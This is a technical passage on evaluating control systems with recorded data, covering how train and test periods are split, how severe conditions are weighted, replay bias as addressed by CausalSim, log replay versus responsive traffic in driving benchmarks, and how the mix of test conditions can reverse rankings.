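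It is safer to delete a reading only when something other than its size suggests an error. For example, a temperature that stays the same to one decimal place for twelve hours suggests a stuck sensor, and a sudden 15-degree drop that no neighbouring station recorded suggests a broken one. If the evidence is unclear, the tester can keep the reading, mark it as doubtful and run the test with and without it.

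Gaps can make a record too mild, because sensors sometimes fail in severe weather. Lyu and Zhou accepted a month if at least 90% of its days had valid observations. That is reasonable for finding typical months, but a January missing its three coldest days because an instrument froze would also pass. Filling a gap by linear interpolation misses any overnight low within it. Readings from a nearby station, adjusted for the usual difference between the two sites, are a better replacement.

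### Splitting by time and by site

Consecutive days usually have similar weather. If a tester assigns days to training and testing at random, most test days will have a near-copy in the training data, and the score will partly reflect what the controller has memorised. It is safer to assign whole years to either training or testing.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of control tasks, including two that split recorded data into training and test sets. In one, the controller decides how much water a dam on Lake Como should release. It trains on 52 years of daily records, starting in 1946, and is tested on the next 13 years. In the other, the controller manages a home battery. Salaorni and colleagues kept the last year of records for testing and also divided the households, with 370 electricity demand profiles for training and 28 for testing.

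Testing on a later year from the same house shows how the controller might do there next winter, while testing on a different house shows whether it would work for a new customer. Data from a held-out site should also come from a held-out period, because two weather stations 20 km apart record the same cold front. A controller trained on one station's data for last January has already trained on nearly the same weather that the other station recorded.

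The order of the training data matters too if the controller is supposed to learn in the building itself. Some earlier experiments let a controller train on a week in April and then on one in February. *Counter-Dyna* runs its training episodes in strict date order, as an occupied house would require.

The tester should split the record into training and test periods before cutting it into episodes. Two-week episodes that start one day apart share 13 of their 14 days, so splitting the episodes at random would put overlapping ones in both the training and test sets.

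### Two test periods for a house in Brussels

Blum, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies*, provide a set of detailed simulated buildings with fixed test periods. The Brussels house that Liebeskind and colleagues used is one of them. Each period lasts two weeks and centres on one day of the year. The rules for choosing that day are:

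- **Peak heating:** the day with the highest heating load over any 15 minutes.
- **Typical heating:** the day whose own highest 15-minute load is closest to, but not above, the median of these daily peaks over the whole year.
- **Mixed:** the day that maximises H + C − |H − C|, where H and C are the day's total heating and cooling loads. The expression equals twice the smaller load, so the rule finds a day that needs a lot of both.

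Choosing periods by load accounts for sunshine and occupants as well as temperature. But the peak rule depends on a single 15-minute interval, so it may not find the coldest two weeks or the longest cold spell.

For the Brussels house, the peak period runs from 17 to 31 January and the typical period from 19 April to 3 May. The typical period falls this late in spring because the median includes summer. Liebeskind and colleagues left out 94 summer days on which the house needs almost no heating. If these days have the 94 lowest peaks of the year, two thirds of the remaining days have a higher peak than the median day. A controller's score in the "typical" period is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in an ordinary week in December.

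Each test starts with a warm-up week in which the building's built-in controller runs the heating. Concrete floors and walls store heat from earlier days, so without a warm-up the first scores would depend on the starting temperatures the tester entered. A controller can also distort the comparison by turning the heating off in the last few hours, which saves energy but leaves the house to get cold after scoring has stopped. The distortion is smaller in a two-week test than in a two-day test.

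Blum and colleagues tell users not to train on any of the test periods. In their example, they fitted an MPC controller's building model to data from the first two weeks of February, starting the day after the peak period ends. A gap between training and test data matters little for this model, because the properties of the walls do not change with the weather. For a controller that learns from rewards, a gap of a week or two would be safer.

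### Ten fortnights from one year

A controller's developer makes many choices by trial, such as how fast the network learns. If the episodes that guide these choices also supply the published score, the score will be too good, as with the selection bias described earlier. Liebeskind and colleagues avoided this by fixing ten 14-day episodes in advance, each with a seven-day warm-up, and using five only for tuning and five only for reporting. They included the two BOPTEST periods and chose the other eight from weather statistics.

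This was necessary because of the amount of tuning. They ran a separate search of 128 trials for each learning method at each weight on comfort, for a total of 28 searches and 3,584 trials.

Training episodes lasted seven days and started on random days outside summer and the ten fixed test episodes. Restricting only the start days can still let training overlap with testing, since a week that starts three days before a test episode runs four days into it. If training episodes also can't start during the warm-up weeks, they don't overlap with the scored periods, because any seven-day episode that starts earlier finishes before scoring begins.

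Liebeskind and colleagues also varied the comfort requirements. For each episode, they randomly drew the width of the comfort range and the times when it changed, then used the same values for every controller. Differences between controllers therefore could not come from an easier schedule.

Two of the five reporting episodes fell in summer, so the main results come from three fortnights, two of them cold. All three are from the same year and use one simulated house in one climate. The design separates tuning from reporting well, but it cannot show how the results would change in another winter. Ten fortnights and their warm-ups take up as many as 30 weeks, so the year has little room for more. A longer weather record would allow the same design with whole winters instead of fortnights.

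### Grouping by severity and assigning weights

Severe weeks are rare, so a random sample of episodes contains few of them. The tester can sort the record into groups and test more episodes from the rare groups than a random sample would include. The tester should group episodes by something that is the same for every controller, such as outdoor temperature, instead of by the controllers' scores.

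The extra severe episodes must then count for less in the average. The weight of one episode is

(group's share of the recorded weeks) / (number of episodes tested from the group).

In this invented example, the record covers 20 heating seasons, or 600 weeks, and the tester runs 20 one-week episodes from each group.

| Group | Recorded weeks | Share | Weight of one episode | Average energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
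| Mild | 360 | 60% | 3% | 100 kWh |
| Cold | 210 | 35% | 1.75% | 200 kWh |
| Severe | 30 | 5% | 0.25% | 320 kWh |

The weighted average is 146 kWh a week. A plain average of the 60 episodes is 207 kWh, which would make a household budget 42% too high. Readers in colder towns can apply different weights if the three group averages are published too.

The number of files recorded for each condition is a poor guide to how much weight that condition should get. Salaorni and colleagues' water supply task has 21 files of normal demand, five of stressful demand and five of extreme demand, all generated by a model of household water use. Picking files at random would make demand extreme 16% of the time, however often it really occurs. Their software lets the user set the probability of drawing from each group during training.

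### What happens to a driving log

*ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) converts several public driving datasets into a common format for simulation. Sensors on the recording cars logged the surrounding traffic. Each scenario file contains a map of the lanes, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, heading and speed of every road user at each moment. The main experiments used 20-second scenarios.

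The dataset also marks whether each road user's data is valid at each moment, and the simulator removes a road user whenever its data is invalid. If a parked van hides a cyclist from the recording car for two seconds, and the dataset has no valid position for that time, the simulated cyclist disappears and then returns. A controller could drive through the empty space without penalty. Anyone using such files should count how often road users vanish near the tested car and either fill in the short gaps or leave those scenarios out.

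Li and colleagues then removed scenarios from the data of Waymo, a self-driving car company, if the recording car moved less than 10 metres or the scene included an overpass. Ten metres in 20 seconds is an average of 1.8 km/h, so the distance filter removes long waits at red lights and crossings. The test would therefore not penalise a controller that sets off too early there. The researchers kept only the Boston recordings from another dataset, nuPlan, so that their databases would be of similar size. These filters left 50,261 scenarios, or about 280 hours out of more than 1,500.

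Every Boston scenario contained traffic cones or barriers, and no Waymo scenario did. Waymo's cars may still have passed roadworks, because a dataset contains only the kinds of object that somebody labelled. Either way, a test on the Waymo scenarios alone cannot show how a controller behaves around cones.

The recording car in Boston sometimes left the marked driving area to get around cones at roadworks, so Li and colleagues did not penalise controllers for crossing the area's boundary. Otherwise, a controller could have lost marks for following the human driver's route.

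Only about 20% of the recorded scenarios had bends, compared with almost all of the program-generated ones. Li and colleagues trained controllers on 40,000 scenarios and tested them on 5,000 other Boston recordings. Controllers trained on half recorded and half generated scenarios reached the destination most often and left the road least often, ahead of those trained only on recordings. A developer can add bends to the training data by including generated scenarios, but if the test weights scenarios by how often they were recorded, bends still count for only about a fifth of the score.

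No scenario was in both the training and the test set, but a training scenario and a test scenario can still come from the same junction or from consecutive parts of the same drive. Putting all scenarios from a drive in the same set would remove the most similar pairs. Doing the same for whole districts would also test the controller on unfamiliar streets. Li and colleagues conclude that no single region or database can cover all traffic situations.

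### How much a record can rule out

If an event has probability q in any year, and years are independent, the chance that it is missing from n years of records is (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, an event with a 10% chance each year has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of being missing from a 20-year record.

| Yearly chance of the event | Missing from 20 years | Missing from 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% |
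| 5% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% |

An event with a 10% yearly chance has a 65% chance of occurring at least once in ten years of use. A tester needs 29 years of data to be 95% sure that the record contains it, and even then there may be only one example. As Wang and Kimbrough note, the worst event of the last hundred years is a single observation, so it is almost no evidence of how much worse the next one might be.

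Wang and Kimbrough make alternative years by resampling a recorded series. One of their methods draws blocks of consecutive readings, so a resampled year might have two cold spells close together where the real year had them a month apart. Wang and Kimbrough intend the results for checking how sensitive a design is, not for forecasting. Simple resampling cannot produce an hour colder than any in the record, and a thousand resampled years contain no more evidence about rare storms than the original data.

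A similar calculation applies to tests without failures. If a controller fails in a proportion p of episodes, the chance of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

The upper limit on the failure rate is 1% with no failures in 300 episodes, 26% with none in ten, and 63% with none in three. One failure in 300 episodes raises the limit to about 1.6%. The limit applies only to episodes like those in the test. If none of the 300 episodes failed but only 15 were severe weeks, the failure rate in severe weeks could still be as high as 18%.

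Collecting 300 non-overlapping fortnights from outside the Brussels summer would take more than 15 years of weather records. A tester could instead start a new fortnight every day and get 258 from a single year, but only 19 of these can be chosen without overlap. Repeated runs of the same fortnight show how much chance affects the controller, but they add no new weather. *Counter-Dyna* describes an earlier experiment in which controllers got 25 to 50 weeks of training from a six-week window, so the same weather was used repeatedly.

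Episodes that don't overlap can still be alike, because a cold winter makes all of its fortnights colder. For groups of m episodes with correlation ρ between members of the same group, a common approximation for the number of independent episodes is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose the 300 episodes come from 20 winters, with 15 from each, and the correlation between episodes within each winter is 0.2. They then provide as much information as about 79 independent episodes, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to nearly 4%. If the controller fails only in a certain kind of winter, the relevant sample size is 20 winters, and up to 14% of winters could be that kind.

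The home battery task has the same weakness. Salaorni and colleagues tested on 28 episodes, as many as the households they had held out, but the test data cover a single year of prices, sunshine and temperatures. The results therefore show much more about how the controller's profit varies between homes than about how it would vary between years. Resampling whole years or sites instead of single episodes gives a more realistic margin of error, if the record contains enough of them.

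### When a record goes out of date

A longer record is more likely to contain a rare event, but its early years may not reflect the current climate. The TMY3 weather files derive from a solar radiation database for 1991 to 2005 (Wilcox and Marion, 2008, *Users Manual for TMY3 Data Sets*). For a place that has warmed since then, the files will tend to overstate heating needs and understate cooling needs.

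A tester can check for this by running one controller on the older and newer halves of a record. If the scores differ by more than the usual variation between years, the newer half should get more weight in the average. The older half remains useful as a source of severe cold spells. The tester can also alter the record. Wang and Kimbrough propose methods that make a series systematically higher or lower to represent a changed climate. The simplest alteration, adding two degrees to every hour, assumes heatwaves will become hotter but not longer, so the tester should report the altered and unaltered results separately.

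People's habits also change. The family in the simulated Brussels house is out from 07:00 to 20:00 every weekday. If many of the controller's customers now work from home, the test will reward the controller for letting the house cool when those customers need heating, even if the weather data are recent. A company that expands from Boston to a city with different roads has the same problem with its driving logs.

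The tester should add new recordings to the test set on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so the tester should keep the old version and run each new controller on both.

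## Replaying recordings when the controller affects what happens next

A tester can validly replay a recorded series only if it is exogenous, which means that it would have been the same whichever controller had been running. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, describe the problem with two equations:

m_t = F(a_t, u_t)

o_{t+1} = G(o_t, m_t, a_t)

Here a is the controller's action, m is the recorded series, o is the state of the simulated part, such as a room's temperature, and u is the unrecorded outside influences on m. Ordinary replay puts the recorded m into the second equation. This is correct only if a does not affect m in the first equation.

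Outdoor weather meets this condition for a thermostat, but other columns of the same log may not. If the occupants opened windows whenever the old controller overheated the house, the window record depends on that controller. Replaying it would let cold air into a house that the new controller had kept comfortable.

Measured download speed fails the condition for a video player, which downloads a film in chunks of a few seconds and chooses the picture quality of each one. A connection speeds up gradually because the available capacity isn't known at the start, so a small, low-quality chunk may arrive before the download reaches full speed. Alomar and colleagues tested whether speeds depended on the controller, using data from Puffer, a streaming service that assigns viewers to controllers at random. Random assignment gives every controller the same mix of networks, so exogenous speeds would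 have had the same distribution under each controller. The distributions clearly differed between two of the controllers, BBA and BOLA2.

Replaying a traffic log becomes unrealistic once the tested car leaves the recorded path or changes its timing, because the other cars don't react to it. If the tested car brakes two seconds earlier than the recording car did, a real driver behind it would brake too, but a replayed car keeps going and may hit it.

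### A cautious controller's speeds, replayed for a bolder one

In this invented example, a network can carry 8 megabits per second, but each download loses half a second at the start. Each chunk holds four seconds of video. The cautious controller requests 4-megabit chunks, and the bolder one requests 20-megabit chunks.

| | Cautious, as recorded | Bolder, in replay | Bolder, on the real network |
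|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 4 Mbit | 20 Mbit | 20 Mbit |
| Download speed | 4 Mbps | 4 Mbps | 6.7 Mbps |
| Download time | 1 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| Change in stored video per chunk | +3 s | −1 s | +1 s |

Suppose the player starts with eight seconds of stored video. In the replay, the bolder controller uses it up, and from the fifth chunk onwards the picture freezes for one second in every five. On the real network, the stored video grows and the picture never freezes, so a tester who relied on the replay would wrongly reject the controller.

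The error also occurs in the other direction. Replaying the bolder controller's speed of 6.7 Mbps for the cautious one gives a download time of 0.6 seconds instead of 1. The error is harmless here because both times are far below four seconds. It is most likely to matter when the replayed download time is close to the length of a chunk.

### How CausalSim reconstructs the missing speeds

In the example, the controller does not affect the network's capacity, so a tester who knew the capacity could calculate the speed for any chunk size. Players do not record capacity, so CausalSim estimates a substitute for it from the chunk sizes and speeds they do record.

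The effect of chunk size on download speed is hard to measure because nobody downloads the same chunk at two sizes under identical conditions. Assigning controllers at random helps because each controller then gets, on average, the same mix of networks. Suppose one controller always requests small chunks and averages 4 Mbps, while another always requests large ones and averages 6 Mbps. If speed is the product of a chunk-size factor and a network factor, large chunks download at 1.5 times the speed of small ones. A session that recorded 3 Mbps with small chunks would then have had 4.5 Mbps with large ones.

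Real networks need a more flexible rule. In the example with the half-second delay, large chunks are 1.67 times as fast at a capacity of 8 Mbps but only 1.36 times as fast at 4 Mbps. CausalSim therefore learns the relationship with three neural networks:

1. The tester collects sessions from several randomly assigned controllers.
2. The first network takes the chosen chunk size and the measured speed, and outputs an estimate of the hidden network state, û.
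3. The second network tries to identify the controller from û. If it does better than chance, û still reflects the controller's choices, and training adjusts the first network to remove that information.
4. The third network uses û, the current amount of stored video and the chunk size to predict what happens next. Training reduces its errors, which forces û to keep the information that matters.
5. To simulate a new controller, the tester computes û for every step of an old session. The new controller then chooses its own chunk sizes, and the third network predicts the result of each choice under the same hidden conditions.

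The first network's training minimises

(prediction error) − κ · (error in identifying the controller),

where κ sets how strongly training removes the controller's influence.

The method still assumes that the controller's actions don't affect the hidden state. A player's choice of picture quality doesn't normally change the speed of the underlying link. A new routing rule would send the data over a different path, so Alomar and colleagues rule out using the method to test one. The assumption could also fail if a more aggressive player were released to every customer at once and congested links that it hadn't congested in a small trial.

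Alomar and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible under certain conditions, one of which is having at least A × r sufficiently different controllers, where A is the number of possible actions and r is the number of hidden factors. With ten quality levels and two hidden factors, that means 20 controllers, but the Puffer data had five. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the guarantee doesn't cover the neural networks, so CausalSim has to be judged by how well it predicts.

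### Predictions for an unseen controller

Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim's predictions by training it on four of the five Puffer controllers and predicting the results of the fifth. They did this for three controllers in turn. They compared CausalSim with ordinary replay and with a neural network trained to predict the next step without correcting for the controller's influence.

| Method | Error in predicted share of time spent frozen |
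|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2–28% |
| Ordinary replay | 49–68% |
| Uncorrected neural network | 29–187% |

They also compared the predicted and actual distributions of stored video, measuring the error as the area between the two cumulative curves. CausalSim's average error was 53% lower than ordinary replay's and 61% lower than the uncorrected network's. In about 30% of the pairings of an old controller with a new one, the uncorrected network did slightly better than CausalSim. The two controllers in those pairings made similar choices, so there was little to correct.

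CausalSim correctly predicted similar results for BOLA1 and BOLA2 but ranked them in the wrong order. It is accurate enough to separate controllers that differ substantially.

The live test involved a larger difference. BOLA1 had frozen the picture 82% more than BBA, and Alomar and colleagues suspected its settings were the cause. They used CausalSim to search for better ones, simulating more than 150 versions of the two controllers in two days. They then tested one retuned version of BOLA1 on Puffer.

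| Source of the estimate | Freezing time of retuned BOLA1 compared with BBA |
|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 34% more |
| CausalSim | 37% less |
| Live test | 30% less |

Ordinary replay had predicted that every version of BOLA1 would freeze more than BBA, so a developer relying on it would have abandoned the better controller. The similarity between the 37% and 30% figures is weaker evidence, because the mix of viewers and networks changed between the two periods. The comparison also covers only one retuned controller on slow connections, and the picture quality measurements were too uncertain to tell whether it differed from BBA in that respect.

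### Three ways to score a driving controller

Driving tests use recordings in three main ways. In open-loop scoring, the controller plans a path from a recorded scene, and the score compares that path with the human driver's. The car never follows the planned path. In log replay, the tested car follows its own plan while the other vehicles repeat the recording. In responsive traffic, a program also moves the other vehicles. The last two are closed-loop for the tested car, but only in responsive traffic can its actions affect the other vehicles.

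Open-loop scores can penalise harmless differences from the human driver. A controller that pulls away from a traffic light one second after the human may be ten metres behind once both are travelling at 36 km/h, which gives it a large open-loop error. Conversely, a controller that ignores the car in front can still have a small error, because a plan to continue along the lane is usually close to what the human did.

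Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that different controllers scored best in open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs. The best open-loop score came from a simple learned controller that extended the car's motion along the centre of its lane. It had no information about other road users, so it could not avoid a stopped car. A rule-based controller, PDM-Closed, scored best in closed-loop tests. It proposes several paths, simulates each one briefly and chooses the path with the best score.

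The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that simulated drivers can also drive unsafely when they have to react to others, even if their models predict recorded paths very accurately. Open-loop accuracy is therefore weak evidence that either the tested controller or the traffic around it will drive safely.

### What unresponsive traffic does to collision counts

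In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between log replay and responsive traffic. They rebuilt recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes and ran four driving controllers in them, using the same starting states for both kinds of traffic. In the responsive version, each vehicle followed its recorded path and speed until something blocked it, and then braked.

| Collisions in 656 paired episodes | Log replay | Responsive traffic |
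|---|---|---|
| Tested car not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Tested car at fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all the collisions that disappeared were replay errors. In log replay, 98% of the not-at-fault collisions were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. Most happened because a replayed vehicle could not slow down for the tested car, which was no longer where the recording car had been.

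Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that log replay also under-counts collisions caused by the tested car. The evidence for this is weaker, because the at-fault rate rose by four percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of two points to a rise of ten. Log replay badly damaged score validity in this experiment, but it did no visible damage to rank validity. The four controllers kept the same order under both kinds of traffic, although neighbouring ones were too close to separate.

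Counting only at-fault collisions is an easy partial fix for testers who have only log replay, but the result depends on how fault is defined. Li and colleagues blamed the tested car unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind, so a car that cut in and was then hit from behind could be judged not at fault.

Rendered images also get worse as the car moves away from the recorded camera positions. Li and colleagues mark each step as trusted only if the car is close enough to the recorded path for its object detection to keep working. In responsive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened during trusted steps. They report the other 36% separately because poor images might have caused those collisions.

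### The rule that moves the other cars

Many responsive simulations use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration:

acceleration = A · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²].

A is the maximum acceleration, v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ is the speed it accelerates to on an empty road, and s is the gap to the vehicle ahead. The target gap s\* grows with speed and with how quickly the gap is closing. If s falls below s\*, the last term exceeds one and the vehicle brakes.

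The formula does not account for neighbouring lanes, so an IDM vehicle will not make room for a car that is trying to merge, and it cannot swerve. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Planners Meet Reality* that such passive traffic can hide a controller's weaknesses and bias rankings. In nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the responsive mode applies only to vehicles, so pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

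Even this simple traffic changes the scores of some learned controllers. *CaRL* (2025) reports that controllers trained on replayed traffic to imitate human drivers scored 85 to 90 out of 100 in replayed nuPlan traffic but had difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. PDM-Closed scored over 92 in both, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in IDM traffic.

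### Two short tests instead of one long simulation

A full closed-loop test is slow because each step has to wait for the previous one. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) approximates an eight-second test with two separate four-second stages.

In the first stage, the controller receives a real recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving. A simulator carries out the plan among IDM vehicles, scores it and records where the car ends up. The controller cannot correct the plan during the simulation.

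The second stage starts from artificial camera views that Cao and colleagues prepared in advance. These show the scene from positions around the human driver's location four seconds later. The positions are half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres on either side, and five metres apart along the road. The controller plans another four seconds from each view, which tests whether it can recover from a position the human driver never occupied.

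Views near the end of the controller's own first plan count most. A view at distance d from that point gets the weight

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

with σ² = 0.1 by default. If distances are in metres, a view 0.2 metres away gets more than nine times the weight of one 0.7 metres away. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average from the second stage, so a crash in the first stage cannot be offset by good driving in the second.

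Cao and colleagues compared these pseudo-simulation scores with eight-second closed-loop scores for 83 controllers in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89, so a linear fit to the pseudo-simulation scores explains about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8). The best single-stage open-loop method explained about 70%. The two-stage test ran each controller an average of 13 times per scenario, versus 80 for the full simulation. With a quarter of the artificial views, the correlation stayed above 0.85.

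The 83 controllers ranged from ones that hold a constant speed to much stronger ones, and many were variants of the same few designs. A high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range than among a few controllers of similar strength. The controllers also received exact positions and maps instead of camera images, so the correlation doesn't measure the quality of the artificial views.

Cao and colleagues checked the artificial images separately with a camera-based controller. It scored 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions, so the artificial images had little effect. Its score fell to 44.2 when they moved the starting positions away from the human's path.

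Pseudo-simulation and the closed-loop test both used IDM traffic, so a high correlation between them cannot reveal errors that IDM causes in both. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict results on real roads.

### Replacing the traffic rule with a learned model

A more realistic simulation can keep the parts of a log that the tested car is unlikely to affect and generate the rest. *MixSim* (2023) infers each driver's route from the recording, then uses a learned model to generate the steering and braking along that route. The tested car probably doesn't influence another driver's decision to take the next exit, but it can influence exactly when that driver brakes. Separating the route from the steering and braking resembles CausalSim's separation of the hidden network state from the measured speed, but MixSim has no randomised data to support its separation.

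*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM vehicles with vehicles controlled by a model trained on driving logs. It scores the same controllers in both kinds of traffic, on one set of random scenarios and one set of hard ones.

| Tested driver | Random, IDM | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
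| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

In the hard scenarios, changing the traffic model reversed the ranking of PDM-Closed relative to both learned controllers, but in the random scenarios PDM-Closed stayed ahead. PDM-Closed uses IDM in its own planning, so IDM traffic may closely match its predictions.

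The last row is a useful check on a traffic model. Human drivers completed these journeys on real roads, yet their recorded paths scored only 68.8 in the hard scenarios with IDM traffic. PDM-Closed's higher score there is not good evidence that it drives better than a human. The human paths scored much higher with learned traffic, which suggests that this traffic moved more like the original traffic.

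Part of that improvement comes from the design of the test. Peng and colleagues simulate only the vehicles that interact most strongly with the tested car, and the rest repeat the log. The traffic therefore stays close to the recording, which helps a controller that does the same more than one that takes a sensible but different path. Controllers trained to imitate human drivers probably benefit too.

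The scoring rules can add to this advantage. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) identifies rules that use closeness to the human's path as a proxy for good driving. These rules penalise controllers that do not imitate humans, even in IDM traffic. A tester can remove them without changing the simulator.

Hagedorn and colleagues also replaced IDM with a learned model, SMART, and found that IDM traffic had made controllers, including learned ones, look too good. Peng and colleagues found that it had made most learned controllers look too bad. Both groups found that rankings changed. Knowing that a traffic model is learned is therefore not enough to predict how hard or how realistic the test will be.

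### Simulated drivers around an unfamiliar car

Traffic models learn from logs in which a human drives the recording car. A new controller may behave in ways those logs do not contain. Common realism tests miss this problem because they let the traffic model control every vehicle, including the one the tested controller would drive. The model can then coordinate all the vehicles to avoid crashes.

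In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prepared 2,636 eight-second scenarios in which the tested car follows a path that differs from the recording, for example by turning a different way or slowing down. They chose paths that would force other drivers to react but left them a reasonable way to avoid a crash. Plain log replay produced at least one collision with the tested car in 83% of the scenarios.

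The table gives the average number of simulated vehicles per scenario that collided with the tested car and were at fault.

| Traffic model | Model controls every car | Tested car follows an outside path |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| Log replay | – | 0.983 |

The best learned models avoided about 86% of the collisions that log replay produced, but they still had 11 to 15 times as many collisions as when they controlled every car. Some of that increase comes from the more difficult paths rather than from controlling fewer cars. Zhang and colleagues selected scenarios with conflicts, so the remaining 14% is not an estimate of how often these models would cause a crash in an ordinary test.

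CATK matched the recordings more closely than SMART did but reacted slightly worse, so a good realism score does not guarantee good reactions. Updating the simulated drivers' plans more than once a second generally helped, because the models received information about the tested car's behavior sooner. A tester can change this setting without retraining the traffic model.

Results for the same traffic model can vary widely between tests. Peng and colleagues reported that the Nexus model collided with the tested car in 1.75% of cases. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 34.5% for Nexus when a rule-based controller drove the car and 38.3% when a learned one did. AutoWorld's own model had rates of 10.5% and 13.1%. The set-ups differ, so the gap can't be attributed to an unfamiliar controller alone. Still, a low collision rate in one published test is not enough to justify using a traffic model with a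 new car.

The aggressiveness of the simulated drivers also affects the score. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a traffic model in which it can be adjusted. In a set of dense-traffic scenes, the rate of collisions with the tested car was 3.8% at the default setting, 2.1% at the most cautious and 15.6% at the most aggressive. A collision rate reported without the setting therefore omits a factor that can change it sevenfold.

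A ranking of controllers is more convincing if it holds across several traffic models. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), for example, runs five driving controllers against several models, including IDM and SMART. A consistent ranking can still be wrong if the models share a mistake, particularly if they learned from the same logs.

Simulated drivers can avoid collisions and still behave unrealistically. One who stops whenever the tested car approaches would pass a collision check but make the test too easy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their responsive traffic matches real driving. Testing this would require recordings of how people react to cars running different controllers, preferably with the controllers assigned at random on the same roads, as Puffer assigns them to viewers.

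## How the choice of test conditions changes which method looks best

Replacing the traffic model can change which driving controller scores highest. The ranking can also reverse when only the mix of test conditions changes.

Let d(x) = J(A, x) − J(B, x) be controller A's lead over controller B in condition x. The lead is negative where B does better. A's lead in the average score is then

J(A, P) − J(B, P) = Σ P(x) · d(x).

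If controller A scores higher than controller B in every condition, B can't have the higher weighted average, because weights are never negative. A also has the better CVaR, the average score over a controller's worst 5% of conditions. If each controller leads in some conditions, putting enough weight on those where B leads makes B the winner.

Suppose A scores 90 in ordinary conditions and 40 in extreme ones, while B scores 85 and 70.

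| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary and five extreme conditions, weighted equally | 48.3 | 72.5 |
| Realistic mix, 2% extreme | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| Worst 10% of the realistic mix | 80 | 82 |

If extremes make up a share w of the test, A averages 90 − 50w and B averages 85 − 15w. They tie at w = 1/7, or about 14%. In general, the winner changes at

w\* = (A's lead in ordinary conditions) / (A's lead in ordinary conditions + B's lead in extreme ones),

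which here is 5 / (5 + 30).

The first row has the same proportions as the six climates that Jang and colleagues used for their thermostats. B wins again in the last row because all the extremes fall within the worst 10% and make up a fifth of that group. In the worst 20% they make up only a tenth, and A wins by 85 to 83.5.

A tester often doesn't need to know exactly how common extremes are. If w is the share of extremes, A leads by 35 × (1/7 − w) points, which is between 3.25 and 4.65 points for any share from 1% to 5%.

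A controller that acted like A in ordinary conditions and like B in extreme ones would score 90 and 70, and neither A nor B could beat it, however the two scores were weighted. *SAH-Drive* (2025) describes a driving controller designed to do this by combining fixed rules for regular traffic with a learned controller for rare situations. Such a combination works only if it detects the rare situation early enough to switch.

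### Fourteen training methods on two sets of terrain

Gilewicz and colleagues tested the controllers for their five four-legged robots on two sets of terrains. The random set has 2,048 terrains, each a mixture of slopes, stairs, bumps, blocks and gaps. A program draws the features at random and shrinks them to a quarter of their full range. The held-out set has seven simpler kinds of terrain that no method trained on, such as a staircase or a row of trenches, at four levels of severity. A run succeeds if the robot travels a set distance without falling.

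The fourteen training methods differ mainly in how they choose the training terrain. Five of them matter here.

| Method | Training terrain |
|---|---|
| DR-easy | Random terrain, shrunk to a tenth of the full range |
| Terrain-CL | A harder version of each terrain once at least half the runs on it succeed |
| SFL | Mostly saved random terrains with the highest p(1 − p), adapted from Rutherford and colleagues |
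| ACCEL | Easy terrains at first, then slightly altered copies of saved ones |
| ACCEL-LP | As ACCEL, but favouring terrains where the learner has recently improved |

The same method led on both test sets for two of the five robots, but the leader differed between the sets for the other three. The table gives each leader's average success rate over five training runs.

| Robot | Method | Random terrain | Held-out terrain |
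|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP | **64.0%** | 40.4% |
| Go1 | Terrain-CL | 62.3% | **45.8%** |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL | **34.1%** | 27.7% |
| Go2 | ACCEL | 27.8% | **33.4%** |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL | **60.1%** | 42.8% |
| Barkour | SFL | 31.1% | **45.2%** |

In each of these three swaps, the difference between the methods is statistically significant on only one set, which is the held-out set for Go1 and Go2 and the random set for Barkour. A change of leader is weak evidence by itself, because near-ties at the top are common. If five methods were equally good on both sets and chance decided their order, a different method would lead the second set four times out of five.

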